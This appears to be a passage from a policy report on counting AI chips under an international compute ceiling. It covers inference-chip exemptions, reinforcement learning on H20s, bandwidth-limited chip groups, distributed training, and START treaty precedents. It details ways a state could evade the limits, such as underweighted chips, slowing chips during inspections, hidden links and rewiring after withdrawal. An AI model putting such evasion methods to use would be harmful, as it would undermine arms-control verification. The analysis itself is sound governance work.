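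Generation used 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, or about 82 percent of the total. That is surprisingly high, because generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If the run had trained once on everything it generated, generation would have been only a quarter of the total. Either the run discarded most of its attempts, or the figure measures the computation the chips could have performed rather than what they did perform. Some discarding is normal, because the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same score. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as models attempt harder problems and succeed less often.

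The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that scattered hardware can do most of the computation in a run like this, but not that it can produce a leading model.

A ceiling counts chips rather than operations, so the division of chips between generation and updates matters more than the division of operations. The split varies widely. *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 of its 72 H800s for generation and 32 for updates. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of AI agents to work together, used six H200s for generation and two for updates in one experiment, and two for each in another. In the experiment with eight chips, the generation chips stored the model at 8 bits while the optimizer worked at 32, so a chip that is too imprecise for updates may still be good enough for generation.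 The largest example is a week-long run at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It used more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generating for every one that trained. The model had hundreds of billions of parameters and was for Alibaba's coding product.

### Mixing weaker and stronger chips

Several groups have used weaker chips for generation, and it usually saved money. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation for a 7-billion-parameter model to 32 H20s in another data center and kept the updates on H800s, which raised throughput per dollar of hardware by 23 to 31 percent. *ECHO-2* (2026) used four A100s to update models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, while a scattered pool of RTX 5090 gaming cards generated the attempts. Models of that size fit on one such card, but the 70-billion-parameter model would need at least five.

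Yan and colleagues found that clusters with both H20s and H800s trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as clusters of H800s alone that cost the same, and more than twice as fast as same-cost clusters of H20s alone. In another test, a mixed cluster of 32 GPUs roughly matched 24 H800s. Judging by its hourly price, the mixed cluster had 8 H800s and 24 H20s. Under a ceiling that counts TPP in full, the 24 H800s would count as 24 H100-equivalents and the mixed cluster as fewer than 12. If the ceiling exempted H20s, the mixed cluster would count as 8.

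How much an H20 contributes depends on the type of problem. Gao and colleagues tested math problems and a game called FrozenLake. The math problems are mostly decode because the model writes long answers in a few turns. The game is mostly prefill because the model takes many turns and has to keep reading new information. The table combines their results with those of Yan and colleagues, converted from equal-cost comparisons to speed per chip.

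| Measure | One H20 relative to one H800 |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 |
| Updating the model | 0.11 |
| Generation, math problems (Yan and colleagues) | 0.95 |
| Generation, math problems (Gao and colleagues) | 0.42 to 0.68 |
| Generation, FrozenLake | As low as 0.18 |

TPP is therefore a fair measure of an H20's value for updates and for generation with a lot of prefill. For math problems, it understates the chip's value by a factor of about three to six.

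When Gao and colleagues trained a model on software engineering tasks, generation took only 54 percent of the time. Updates took 23 percent, and most of the rest went to preparing the simulated computers in which the model worked. In a test with a mix of tasks, 208 H20s generated attempts more slowly than 72 H800s, which cost about the same in total. But the 208 H20s would count as only 31 H100-equivalents by TPP, so a party limited by its ceiling might prefer them even though they were the worse buy.

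Slow connections are a limited obstacle. *AuroraRL* (2026) calculates that sending a 16-gigabyte model takes 1.3 seconds over a fast data-center network and 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, compared with about 45 seconds to generate a batch. In *StreamRL*, sending even a 72-billion-parameter model over a dedicated 80-gigabit link took less than 2 percent of each cycle. A government could easily afford such a link between its own data centers.

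### What an exemption leaves outside the ceiling

Suppose generation takes 70 percent of the computation in a reinforcement learning run, measured by the chips it occupies. A party with 50,000 H100s and nothing else would use 35,000 for generation and 15,000 for updates. If the ceiling exempts inference chips, the party can move all the generation to them and use all 50,000 H100s for updates. The run can then grow until the H100s are only 30 percent of it:

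50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = about 167,000 H100s' worth of computation.

About 117,000 of that would be outside the ceiling. The exemption doubles the largest possible run if generation takes half of the computation, and multiplies it by 5.5 if generation takes 82 percent, the share reported for *INTELLECT-2*.

The next table shows the effect of different rules if the exempt or discounted chips are H20s and each generates text at 95 percent of an H100's speed, as in the tests by Yan and colleagues. In each row, the party chooses the mix of chips that allows the largest run.

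| Rule for H20s | H100s | H20s | Largest run, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 50,000 | 123,000 | 167,000 |
| Count at half their TPP | 42,000 | 104,000 | 141,000 |
| Count at full TPP | 37,000 | 90,000 | 122,000 |
| Separate cap of 60,000 chips | 50,000 | 60,000 | 107,000 |
| Count by TPP or memory bandwidth, whichever is higher | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The 123,000 H20s in the first row would cost about $1.5 billion at $12,000 each, which a government could afford. Even under a rule that counts them at full TPP, the party can run more than twice as much reinforcement learning as it could with H100s alone. Only the last rule, which counts each H20 as 1.19 H100s, removes this advantage.

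These results depend on the type of problem. If the run used only tasks like FrozenLake, and an H20 generated at only 18 percent of an H100's speed, counting at full TPP would allow a run of about 56,000 H100s, close to the intended limit. But a party could choose problems that suited its chips or, as Alibaba's system does, send each type of problem to the hardware that handles it best.

The calculation also applies only to reinforcement learning. In pre-training, every chip has to help compute gradients, so chips that only generate text couldn't do most of the work. A ceiling that exempted true inference-only chips would therefore still limit pre-training. But a party could start from an existing model, including one that another developer has published, and use its whole allowance for reinforcement learning.

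For the same reason, even a perfect inference-only chip would leave the first row of the table almost unchanged, because generation never requires a backward pass. A chip would be useless for reinforcement learning only if it could not accept new parameters, and then its owner could never update the model it served. An exemption for inference-only chips therefore makes sense in an agreement that covers only pre-training. If the parties also want to limit reinforcement learning, they have to count these chips by how fast they generate text.

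## Limiting general-purpose chips to inference

Drafters could also give an ordinary training-capable chip, such as an H100, a lower counting weight than others of the same model once its owner has accepted a restriction that makes it impractical for training. CNAS (2024) similarly recommended that the US Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests restrictions such as selling chips in fixed sets and limiting their communication bandwidth.

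### How fixed groups work

Fixed groups rely on the fact that chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. The operator gives the chips fast links within each group and very slow links to anything outside it. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed that manufacturers build such groups at the factory. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips already in use.

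1. The operator wires the chips into groups of 128, with links of about 400 gigabits per second inside each group.
2. All traffic into and out of a group passes through network equipment with a physical switch. In its normal position, the equipment carries only 1 megabit per second in each direction.
3. Security cameras and random inspections confirm the position of the switch and the absence of extra cables. A metal enclosure around the group can block radio signals.
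4. Every 48 hours or so, the operator may switch briefly to full speed to load a new model.

Inspectors don't need to see the model's parameters, the operator's code or the users' text.

The table shows how long different kinds of data would take to leave or enter a group. The gradient and cache figures are for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The figures for text are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 17 bits per token.

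| Data | Size | At 25 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 16-bit gradients | 140 GB | 45 seconds | 13 days |
| Cache for one conversation of 4,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 0.4 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| Prompts that 128 H100s can read in a second | 85 KB | Under 0.1 ms | 0.7 seconds |
| Text that 128 H100s can generate in a second | 17 KB | Under 0.1 ms | 0.1 seconds |

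This limit lets text through easily, but not the gradients that chips exchange during training. Nvidia slowed the A800's links to meet the 2022 export threshold, but they were still more than a million times as fast as the limit.

The restriction has some drawbacks for inference. Many operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, but the cache is too large to send from one group to another, so each group would have to do both. The limit is also tight for smaller models. A group should be able to read prompts about six times as fast with the 70-billion-parameter model as with the 405-billion one, which would require nearly 500 kilobytes per second, four times what the link can carry. Chat would be unaffected, but a service that searched long documents would need compression, smaller groups or a higher limit.

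### Training with infrequent communication

The main objection to fixed groups is that chips can train a model together without exchanging gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then exchange the net changes in their parameters, combine them and continue from the result. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts communication by a factor of 100. Developers can cut it further by sending only the largest changes, at low precision, and saving the rest for later exchanges.

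Models trained this way have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, synchronized over the internet only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and sent an update every 30 steps, compressed by a factor of more than 146.

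Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but did worse on several tests of common-sense reasoning. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and the models also differed in data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, in which the method matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups could also run at different speeds and on different generations of chip, which would help a party that had to train on a mix of chips.

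Communicating less often eventually makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight groups and connections of 100 megabits per second. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
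| 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

Larger models probably tolerate long intervals better, so these figures may overstate the problem for a leading developer.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that large-scale training over 100-megabit connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place, and far more over 10-megabit connections. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of what Scher and colleagues would allow in one run. Estimates for much larger runs are therefore extrapolations.

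These results are a bigger problem for limits on cluster size than for fixed groups. A hidden site could use ordinary broadband, while a fixed group's inspected link would be 100 times slower than the one in Rahman's estimate. Each update in the Covenant run was about 2 gigabytes after compression, which would take 4.4 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. A group of 128 H100s could finish the 30 steps between updates in less than two minutes, so training would take more than 150 times as long. To keep the chips busy, the developer would have to run about 4,700 steps between exchanges, far more than in the experiment above.

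Scher and Thiergart allowed for such methods when they chose the limit. They assumed that developers could exchange data 100 times less often and compress it by another factor of 100. They then set the limit low enough to slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold. The methods published in 2026 don't overcome that limit.

### Smaller groups, lower limits and inspection

A bigger weakness is the size of the groups. At 40 percent of full speed, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than eight months without sending anything outside the group. Groups of 128 are therefore too large for an agreement that prohibits runs of that size, though one group would need more than 60 years to reach 10^26.

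A group of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A group of eight would have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to serve the 70-billion-parameter model but well below the 1,120 gigabytes needed to train it conventionally. If several groups shared one copy of the model, they would have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that their limit would allow only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

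Operators can work around limited memory by moving training records off the chips when the records aren't in use, as Covenant's participants did. Their example also shows why a group limit should cover memory as well as the number of chips, since a B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100.

Smaller groups make large models harder to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it doesn't fit on eight H100s without compression. Large mixture-of-experts models need big clusters to run efficiently. This effect might be desirable in an agreement also meant to restrict the use of very large models.

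Drafters could also limit outgoing data more tightly than incoming data, because a chatbot usually reads more than it writes. A limit of 17 kilobytes per second would be enough for the text that a group generates with the 405-billion-parameter model, while a Covenant-sized update would take more than 32 hours to send. But such a low limit would rule out most image and video generation, which might have to move to sites with closer supervision.

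Limiting general-purpose chips to inference works only if inspectors can find hidden connections. A link of 500 megabits per second, about as fast as a 5G phone connection, could be enough for distributed training. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate.

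Repairs are another difficulty. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a stock of 50,000 H100s would have about one interruption an hour. Many of these wouldn't require a new chip, but inspectors would still have to supervise frequent replacements. A group of chips that the manufacturer has locked together would need a secure way to accept a replacement, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question. They also describe an adjustable cap, in which chips check one another's cryptographic identities and connect to no more than an authorized number of others. That would make repairs easier, but an attacker could try to raise the cap.

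Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, and using inspections and whistleblowers. A stock ceiling already requires chip tracking. Distributed training is less efficient than training in one place, so a party that relied on it would need more chips, all of which would count toward the ceiling.

Unlike true inference-only chips, fixed groups would also hinder reinforcement learning. The groups could generate attempts and send out the text, but they would need new parameters after each update. Sending 140 gigabytes of parameters at 1 megabit per second takes 13 days, so the groups would have to wait until the switch was next open. In the *INTELLECT-2* experiments, using attempts from a model four steps out of date did no harm, but after two days a model would usually be much further behind. A developer might get around this by updating only a small adapter,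 since a 100-megabyte one would take 13 minutes to send.

### When a party leaves the agreement

Fixed groups of chips made with network equipment are easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, because the parties could lift the restriction if large training runs became safe. They acknowledge that it also makes the agreement easy to break.

This is a serious flaw for a stock ceiling, which is meant to limit what a party could do the day after it left the agreement. Suppose the ceiling is 50,000 H100-equivalents and an H100 in a fixed group counts as a quarter of one. A party could then hold 200,000 H100s in fixed groups. If it expelled the inspectors and rewired the chips, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at 40 percent of full speed, compared with 58 days with 50,000 H100s. Rewiring would take time, especially if the party had to buy fast switches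 and cables first, so the agreement could also limit stocks of those. But the delay would give the other parties only a short warning.

### Restrictions inside the chip

A restriction built into the chip might last longer than one in the network, but software locks have a poor record. In February 2021, Nvidia announced a limit that roughly halved how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It later applied similar limits to other gaming cards. By May 2022, mining software had restored full or nearly full speed on most of the limited cards.

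In February 2021, Nvidia also announced a line of cards made only for cryptocurrency mining. These had less general computing ability, and many became surplus when Ethereum stopped using GPUs. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested a workaround on the CMP 170HX, which uses the same chip design as the A100. The workaround made 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast and some language-model inference more than three times as fast. It only partly removed the card's limits, because the card still had 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's. Xing didn't test training.

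Miners and hobbyists did this without Nvidia's help, and a government trying to train a prohibited model would have far more money and motivation. This supports giving credit only for permanent hardware restrictions, such as the A800's blown fuses.

If chips needed expiring licenses, those of a party that left the agreement would gradually stop working. Each chip would work only with a cryptographic license from a regulator, which would run out after a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each tracking how much computation the license still allows. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But on-chip metering and licensing still need years of development, and a government would be reluctant to let its rivals shut down its hospitals' computers by withholding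 a license.

Another approach would slow training but not decode. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated several restrictions on Nvidia's A100 to find a way to slow a dangerous AI system while it was running, without shutting down the chip. The table shows how much the chip slowed when each resource fell to an eighth of its normal level, or when the delay rose eightfold.

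| Restriction | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower output from the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |
| Longer delay in reaching the shared cache | 3% | 80% |

The shared cache is a small, fast memory on the chip. Shrinking it slows prefill because the chip must keep fetching reused data from main memory, but it hardly affects decode, which reuses little data. This difference narrows when the chip decodes for many users together. In the simulation, the restrictions that mainly affect prefill became the more effective ones once the chip processed somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens at a time.

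Ma and colleagues didn't test training. A smaller cache would probably slow the forward pass of training considerably, because that pass resembles prefill, but it might affect the backward pass and parameter update differently. Programmers would also have a strong incentive to write training software that needed less cache. Ma and colleagues expect little room for improvement because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware, but they didn't test programs written specifically for the restricted chip.

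If training did slow by 80 percent, the chip would be much like the H20, slow at training and nearly as fast as before at decode. It would have the same weakness under a ceiling, since a party could use it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The restriction would not change the chip's TPP, so the parties would have to test the chip to set its weight. They would also need the restriction to be permanent, but Ma and colleagues designed theirs to be switched on and off.

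### Which restrictions justify a lower weight

How well the restriction holds depends on who might try to remove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes companies, other private groups and governments, and argues that governance hardware should reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to tamper with. That standard works well against anyone who needs to avoid detection, but does little to stop a government that has decided to leave an agreement and tamper openly.

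| Restriction | Company under national law | Government that might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups made with inspected network equipment | Lower weight | Full weight, or a separate cap |
| Software lock | Full weight | Full weight |
| Circuits permanently disabled | Weight based on the remaining performance | Weight based on the remaining performance |
| Fixed groups or licenses enforced inside the chip | Lower weight after independent testing | Full weight until rival engineers have tried and failed to defeat them |
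| Smaller cache | Full weight until someone has tested training | Full weight until someone has tested training |

A government could use the lower weights when dividing its national allowance among companies. It might let a cloud provider that kept its chips in inspected groups hold more chips than a developer with an unrestricted cluster. But the provider's chips would still have to count in full toward the country's total under an international ceiling, because the government could order the provider to rewire them.

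Negotiators who want to reward fixed groups in an international agreement would do better with a separate cap than a discount. If each party could hold 15,000 H100s in fixed groups on top of a main ceiling of 50,000, a party that left would have at most 65,000 H100s, rather than 200,000. Inspected groups would also make cheating slower and easier to detect while the agreement lasted.

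## Setting the weights, checking them and revising them

A party complies with a stock ceiling, C, if its weighted total of chips is no higher than C. The total is the number of chips in each class times that class's counting weight, summed over all classes. Inspectors can count the chips, but the weights depend on what the ceiling is for. For a chip like Nvidia's H20, the choice of weight can change the total far more than any likely counting error.

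### Three bases for a weight

Drafters could base a weight on a chip's peak arithmetic speed, on how fast it generates text, or on how well it would train models after the best conversion engineers could feasibly carry out.

| Basis | Weight of an H20 | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (TPP) | 0.15 | A limit on pre-training, when the parties have no test results they both trust |
| Usefulness for inference (memory bandwidth) | 1.19 | A limit on deployment or on reinforcement learning |
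| Training value after conversion | 0.11 to 0.21 | A limit on pre-training, when the parties can test chips |

A weight based on peak arithmetic comes from the chip's specification sheet, so the parties don't have to agree on any software, and the weight doesn't change when software improves. Peak arithmetic is a poor predictor of how fast a chip generates text, so an agreement meant to limit how many copies of a model a party can run should use memory bandwidth instead.

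Training value is the most accurate basis for a limit on pre-training, but the hardest to establish. The parties would need a reference job, such as training one agreed model for a few days on several thousand chips of each type. Each type's weight would be the number of tokens processed per second per chip, divided by the H100's figure. A small test wouldn't be enough, because it would miss the slowdown from coordinating a large cluster.

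A party that owned many H20s would want them to do badly in this test, so engineers from a rival country should be allowed to write and run the software. The result could also go out of date quickly. Better code nearly tripled the training speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C on the same hardware.

### One stock, several totals

Suppose a party holds 40,000 H100s and 200,000 H20s, and the ceiling is 100,000 H100-equivalents.

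| Rule for H20s | Weight | H20s count as | Total | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | Yes |
| Peak arithmetic | 0.15 | 30,000 | 70,000 | Yes |
| Training value, highest estimate | 0.21 | 42,000 | 82,000 | Yes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 239,000 | 279,000 | No |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 | 240,000 | 280,000 | No |

If H20s are exempt, the party can buy another 60,000 H100s. If H20s count by memory capacity, it has to give up 150,000 of them to keep its H100s. The hardware is the same in every row, so whether the party complies depends only on the counting rule.

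The party would break the limit at any weight above

(100,000 − 40,000) ÷ 200,000 = 0.30.

All the estimates of the H20's training value are below 0.30, and both memory measures are far above it. Negotiators could therefore agree that this party complied with a limit on training without settling the exact training value, but they would have to settle whether the ceiling also covers inference.

Parties that want to limit both could calculate two totals and set a limit for each. With limits of 100,000 by arithmetic and 300,000 by memory bandwidth, the stock in the example would be within both limits. The party could then add about 21,000 H100s before it reached the bandwidth limit.

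### What a wrong discount costs

Suppose the treaty counts an H20 as 0.05 of an H100, but the chip trains as well as 0.15 of one. The party's 200,000 H20s count as 10,000 H100s and train like 30,000, so 20,000 H100-equivalents are hidden. In general, if a class has n chips, a weight of w and a true training value of t,

hidden capacity = n(t − w).

The party can increase n, so the damage isn't limited to the chips it holds when the treaty takes effect. If it fills the whole ceiling with the underweighted chip, it can hold C ÷ w of them, and they train like

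C × (t ÷ w)

Suppose an H20 counts as 0.05 H100s toward the ceiling (its weight, w) but trains like 0.15 H100s (its training performance, t). A ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents then allows two million H20s, which train like 300,000 H100s. When there are many classes of chip, a party seeking the most training capacity would choose the class with the highest ratio of t to w, so a single weight that is too low can let it exceed the intended limit even if all the others are right.

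Cost limits how many H100s a party would swap for H20s. Giving up one H100 lets a party hold 20 more H20s under the limit, and these have the training capacity of three H100s. At $31,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an H20, the swap costs an extra $209,000 and adds the training capacity of two H100s. The next table shows the best mix for a party that starts with no chips.

| Budget for chips | H100s | H20s | Counted total | Trains like |
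|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 H100s |
| $5 billion | 91,000 | 182,000 | 100,000 | 118,000 H100s |
| $10 billion | 67,000 | 660,000 | 100,000 | 166,000 H100s |
| $24 billion | 0 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 H100s |

A party with $3.1 billion or less would buy only H100s, because they provide more training compute per dollar. Above that, each additional H100-equivalent costs about $105,000, more than three times the price of an H100. Companies would rarely pay that much, but a government that had reached its ceiling might. Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025, so purchases on this scale are realistic.

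If an H20's weight were set too high, at 0.30 for example, parties would replace H20s with H100s and lose a good inference chip, but their training capacity would stay within the ceiling. With a weight of 0.15 and a true value of 0.21, however, a party could exceed the intended limit by up to 40 percent. When the evidence gives a range, a limit on training should therefore use a weight near the top of it.

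### How START I discounted bombers

The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 is the closest precedent for counting weights. In the treaty, a "warhead" was a unit of account rather than a physical object, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains. Each type of missile or bomber counted as a fixed number of warheads. A bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as half the number of those missiles it was allowed to carry.

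| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Number of bombers that got the discount | 150 | 180 |
| Most warheads left uncounted | 1,500 | 1,440 |

Each side could therefore have about a quarter more warheads than the treaty's limit of 6,000. According to Pifer's *New START* (2010), the United States had pushed for the discount because bombers are slow, can be called back and have to get past air defenses.

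The discount applied only to a fixed number of aircraft. Any bomber beyond the 150th or 180th counted for every cruise missile it was equipped to carry. A chip ceiling could copy this rule by counting the first 100,000 H20s as 0.05 H100-equivalents each and the rest as 0.15. If 0.15 is the right weight, the discount would leave at most 10,000 H100-equivalents uncounted, however many H20s a party bought.

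START I also allowed at most 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads to be on ballistic missiles, so a country couldn't use all the room freed by the discount on missiles. New START, which replaced it in 2011, had no such sublimit and counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) objected that bombers could carry 6 to 20 weapons and that countries could use the freed room for missiles. For example, sixty bombers would count as 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed. At ten per bomber, they would count as 600, so the one-warhead rule leaves room for 540 more warheads on missiles.

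The negotiators had a practical reason for the low number. Pifer notes that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so inspectors would have had nothing to count. The United States offered to count the weapons assigned to each bomber, but Russia objected to the openness this would require, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a website on Russia's arsenal. The site points out that a fixed count of ten per bomber would have required no openness. Likewise, weighting an H20 at 0.15 makes inspection no harder than weighting it at 0.05.

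A discount is also justified only while the class keeps the qualities that earned it. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* warned that Russia could put ballistic missiles on its bombers, which START I had prohibited. Each bomber could then launch fast weapons and still count as one warhead. A discount for an inference chip that is slow at training could fail in the same way, because the chip could generate attempts for reinforcement learning nearly as fast as an H100.

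START I's fixed numbers for missiles had the opposite fault of overcounting warheads. In July 2009, the treaty's rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed only about 2,200. The gap arose because many missiles carried fewer warheads than the number assigned to their type. New START switched to counting the warheads actually on each missile, which required more inspections to check those counts. A chip ceiling with one weight per model would likewise overcount chips that do harmless work, and correcting this would mean inspecting what each chip was doing.

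New START's negotiators refused to make one such distinction. They counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles as if they were nuclear, because telling the two apart would have taken far more intrusive inspections. Pifer thought the burden was small, since the United States was likely to deploy very few conventional warheads on these missiles. Counting inference chips in full would be a much greater burden, because parties have so many.

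### The dispute over reversible conversions

New START counted a launcher or bomber until its owner eliminated it or converted it so that it couldn't be used for nuclear weapons. The rules for elimination and conversion were far less demanding than those in START I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

By February 2018, the United States had removed 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers from its count by converting them. Together they equaled 12 percent of the 800 launchers and bombers the treaty allowed. Russia said it couldn't confirm that the conversions had worked.

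According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), the United States appears to have disabled four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. Both changes could be reversed. Bomber conversions are even harder to make permanent, since the main difference between a nuclear and a conventional bomber is a socket that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft's equipment.

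The United States replied that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could inspect the tubes while the treaty was in force. The website at first largely sided with Russia and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. It softened its view after a reader pointed out that the treaty's protocol listed removing the gas generator as an acceptable method. Negotiators seem to have kept the procedures simple partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion under START I.

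In March 2019, Russia's ambassador said his country wouldn't discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with Russia's concerns about conversion. The two countries extended it in 2021. It expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

The American argument is weaker for a chip ceiling than it was for submarines, because inspections can't stop a party from removing a restriction after it leaves the treaty. This is another reason to lower a chip's weight only for permanent changes. The treaty should list the accepted methods of making those changes for each chip model.

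START I had a stricter rule that drafters could borrow. A country could lower the number of warheads counted for some types of missile, but by no more than 1,250 in total. If it lowered the number by more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, according to the treaty text in the State Department's *START Treaty*. For chips, the equivalent rule would require a party to blow fuses on the die and would cap how much of its stock it could reclassify this way.

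### Confirming a chip's class

Inspectors can't tell much about a chip from the outside. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray the trucks leaving a factory, because a missile is hard to disguise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring chip production is more complicated. An H20 and an H100 contain the same die, so inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

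Serial numbers are the simplest way to check the register. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party's register to include them where they exist, along with the links between the chips. New START's negotiators similarly planned to give each heavy bomber its own identification number, according to Inside Defense. Inspectors could pick numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, then pick chips at random in the data center and look for them in the register.

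Inspectors could then test a sample. If a fraction f of the declared H20s are really faster chips, the chance that a random sample of m chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

Suppose 1 percent of the 200,000 H20s in the example are really H200s, which have the arithmetic speed of an H100. Counting these 2,000 chips as H20s understates the stock by about 1,700 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the ceiling. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one H200. If 5 percent were H200s, a sample of 59 would give the same chance.

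The sample has to be spread over many servers, because a party would probably put its H200s together in servers of eight. Testing every chip in 38 servers would take as much work as testing 300 chips in 300 servers, but would have only a 32 percent chance of finding an H200.

Each test could measure arithmetic speed with a large matrix multiplication and memory bandwidth with a copying task. The US rule of January 2026 already requires similar tests of chips bound for China. But a test only proves that a chip is at least as fast as its result. An owner could install software that slows an H200 to the speed of an H20 whenever inspectors are present. Inspectors should therefore use their own software and check some chips against the manufacturer's records.

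Those records are useful because so few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory and that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. They propose tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Inspectors could then check that every working die from the factory had become a registered H100, H200 or H20.

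Inspectors could do the same for memory. A stock of 200,000 H20s with 96 gigabytes each uses 19.2 million gigabytes, while the same number of the 141-gigabyte version would use 28.2 million. If memory makers' shipments were 9 million gigabytes higher than the register implied, inspectors would know something was wrong, but not where the extra memory was.

Owners can't easily add memory to an H20, because its memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, but workshops have already doubled the memory of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, from 24 to 48 gigabytes. Inspectors can find added memory by filling it with a known pattern and reading the pattern back, or by opening the card and looking at the memory chips. If the treaty counts each card by arithmetic or memory capacity, whichever is higher, the extra memory raises an upgraded 4090's weight from 0.33 to 0.60. If the treaty uses bandwidth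 instead of capacity, the weight stays at 0.33 unless the workshop also speeds up the memory, so checking for added memory becomes much less important.

START I had a useful rule for types with several versions. If any bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as equipped, except those that inspectors could tell apart. Under a ceiling that counted memory capacity, a party with both versions of the H20 would have to make them distinguishable or count all 200,000 as the larger one. Counting them all as the larger one would give 352,500 H100-equivalents instead of 240,000. The owner would have to prove the difference, which is easier than requiring inspectors to disprove it.

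Chips that leave the stock also need checking. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and would prohibit salvaging their parts without permission. Without certification, a party could report 5 percent of its H100s as broken each year and keep using them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says these checks could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Later chips could identify themselves remotely using a secret key stored inside each one. But anyone who extracted a key could make other hardware pose as that chip, so remote checks would need much better chip security.

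Registers and visits work only while the party cooperates. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the United States lost one of its main sources of information about Russian conversions after Russia stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required. If a party to a chip ceiling stopped sending notifications, records from chip and memory makers in other countries would remain available, which is another reason to collect them. Those records would be less useful for checking a country that made its own chips.

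### Revising weights and the ceiling

Better algorithms can affect a ceiling in two ways, and each needs a different correction. Some make every chip more useful. A party's training capability is roughly

a × (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + … + nₖtₖ),

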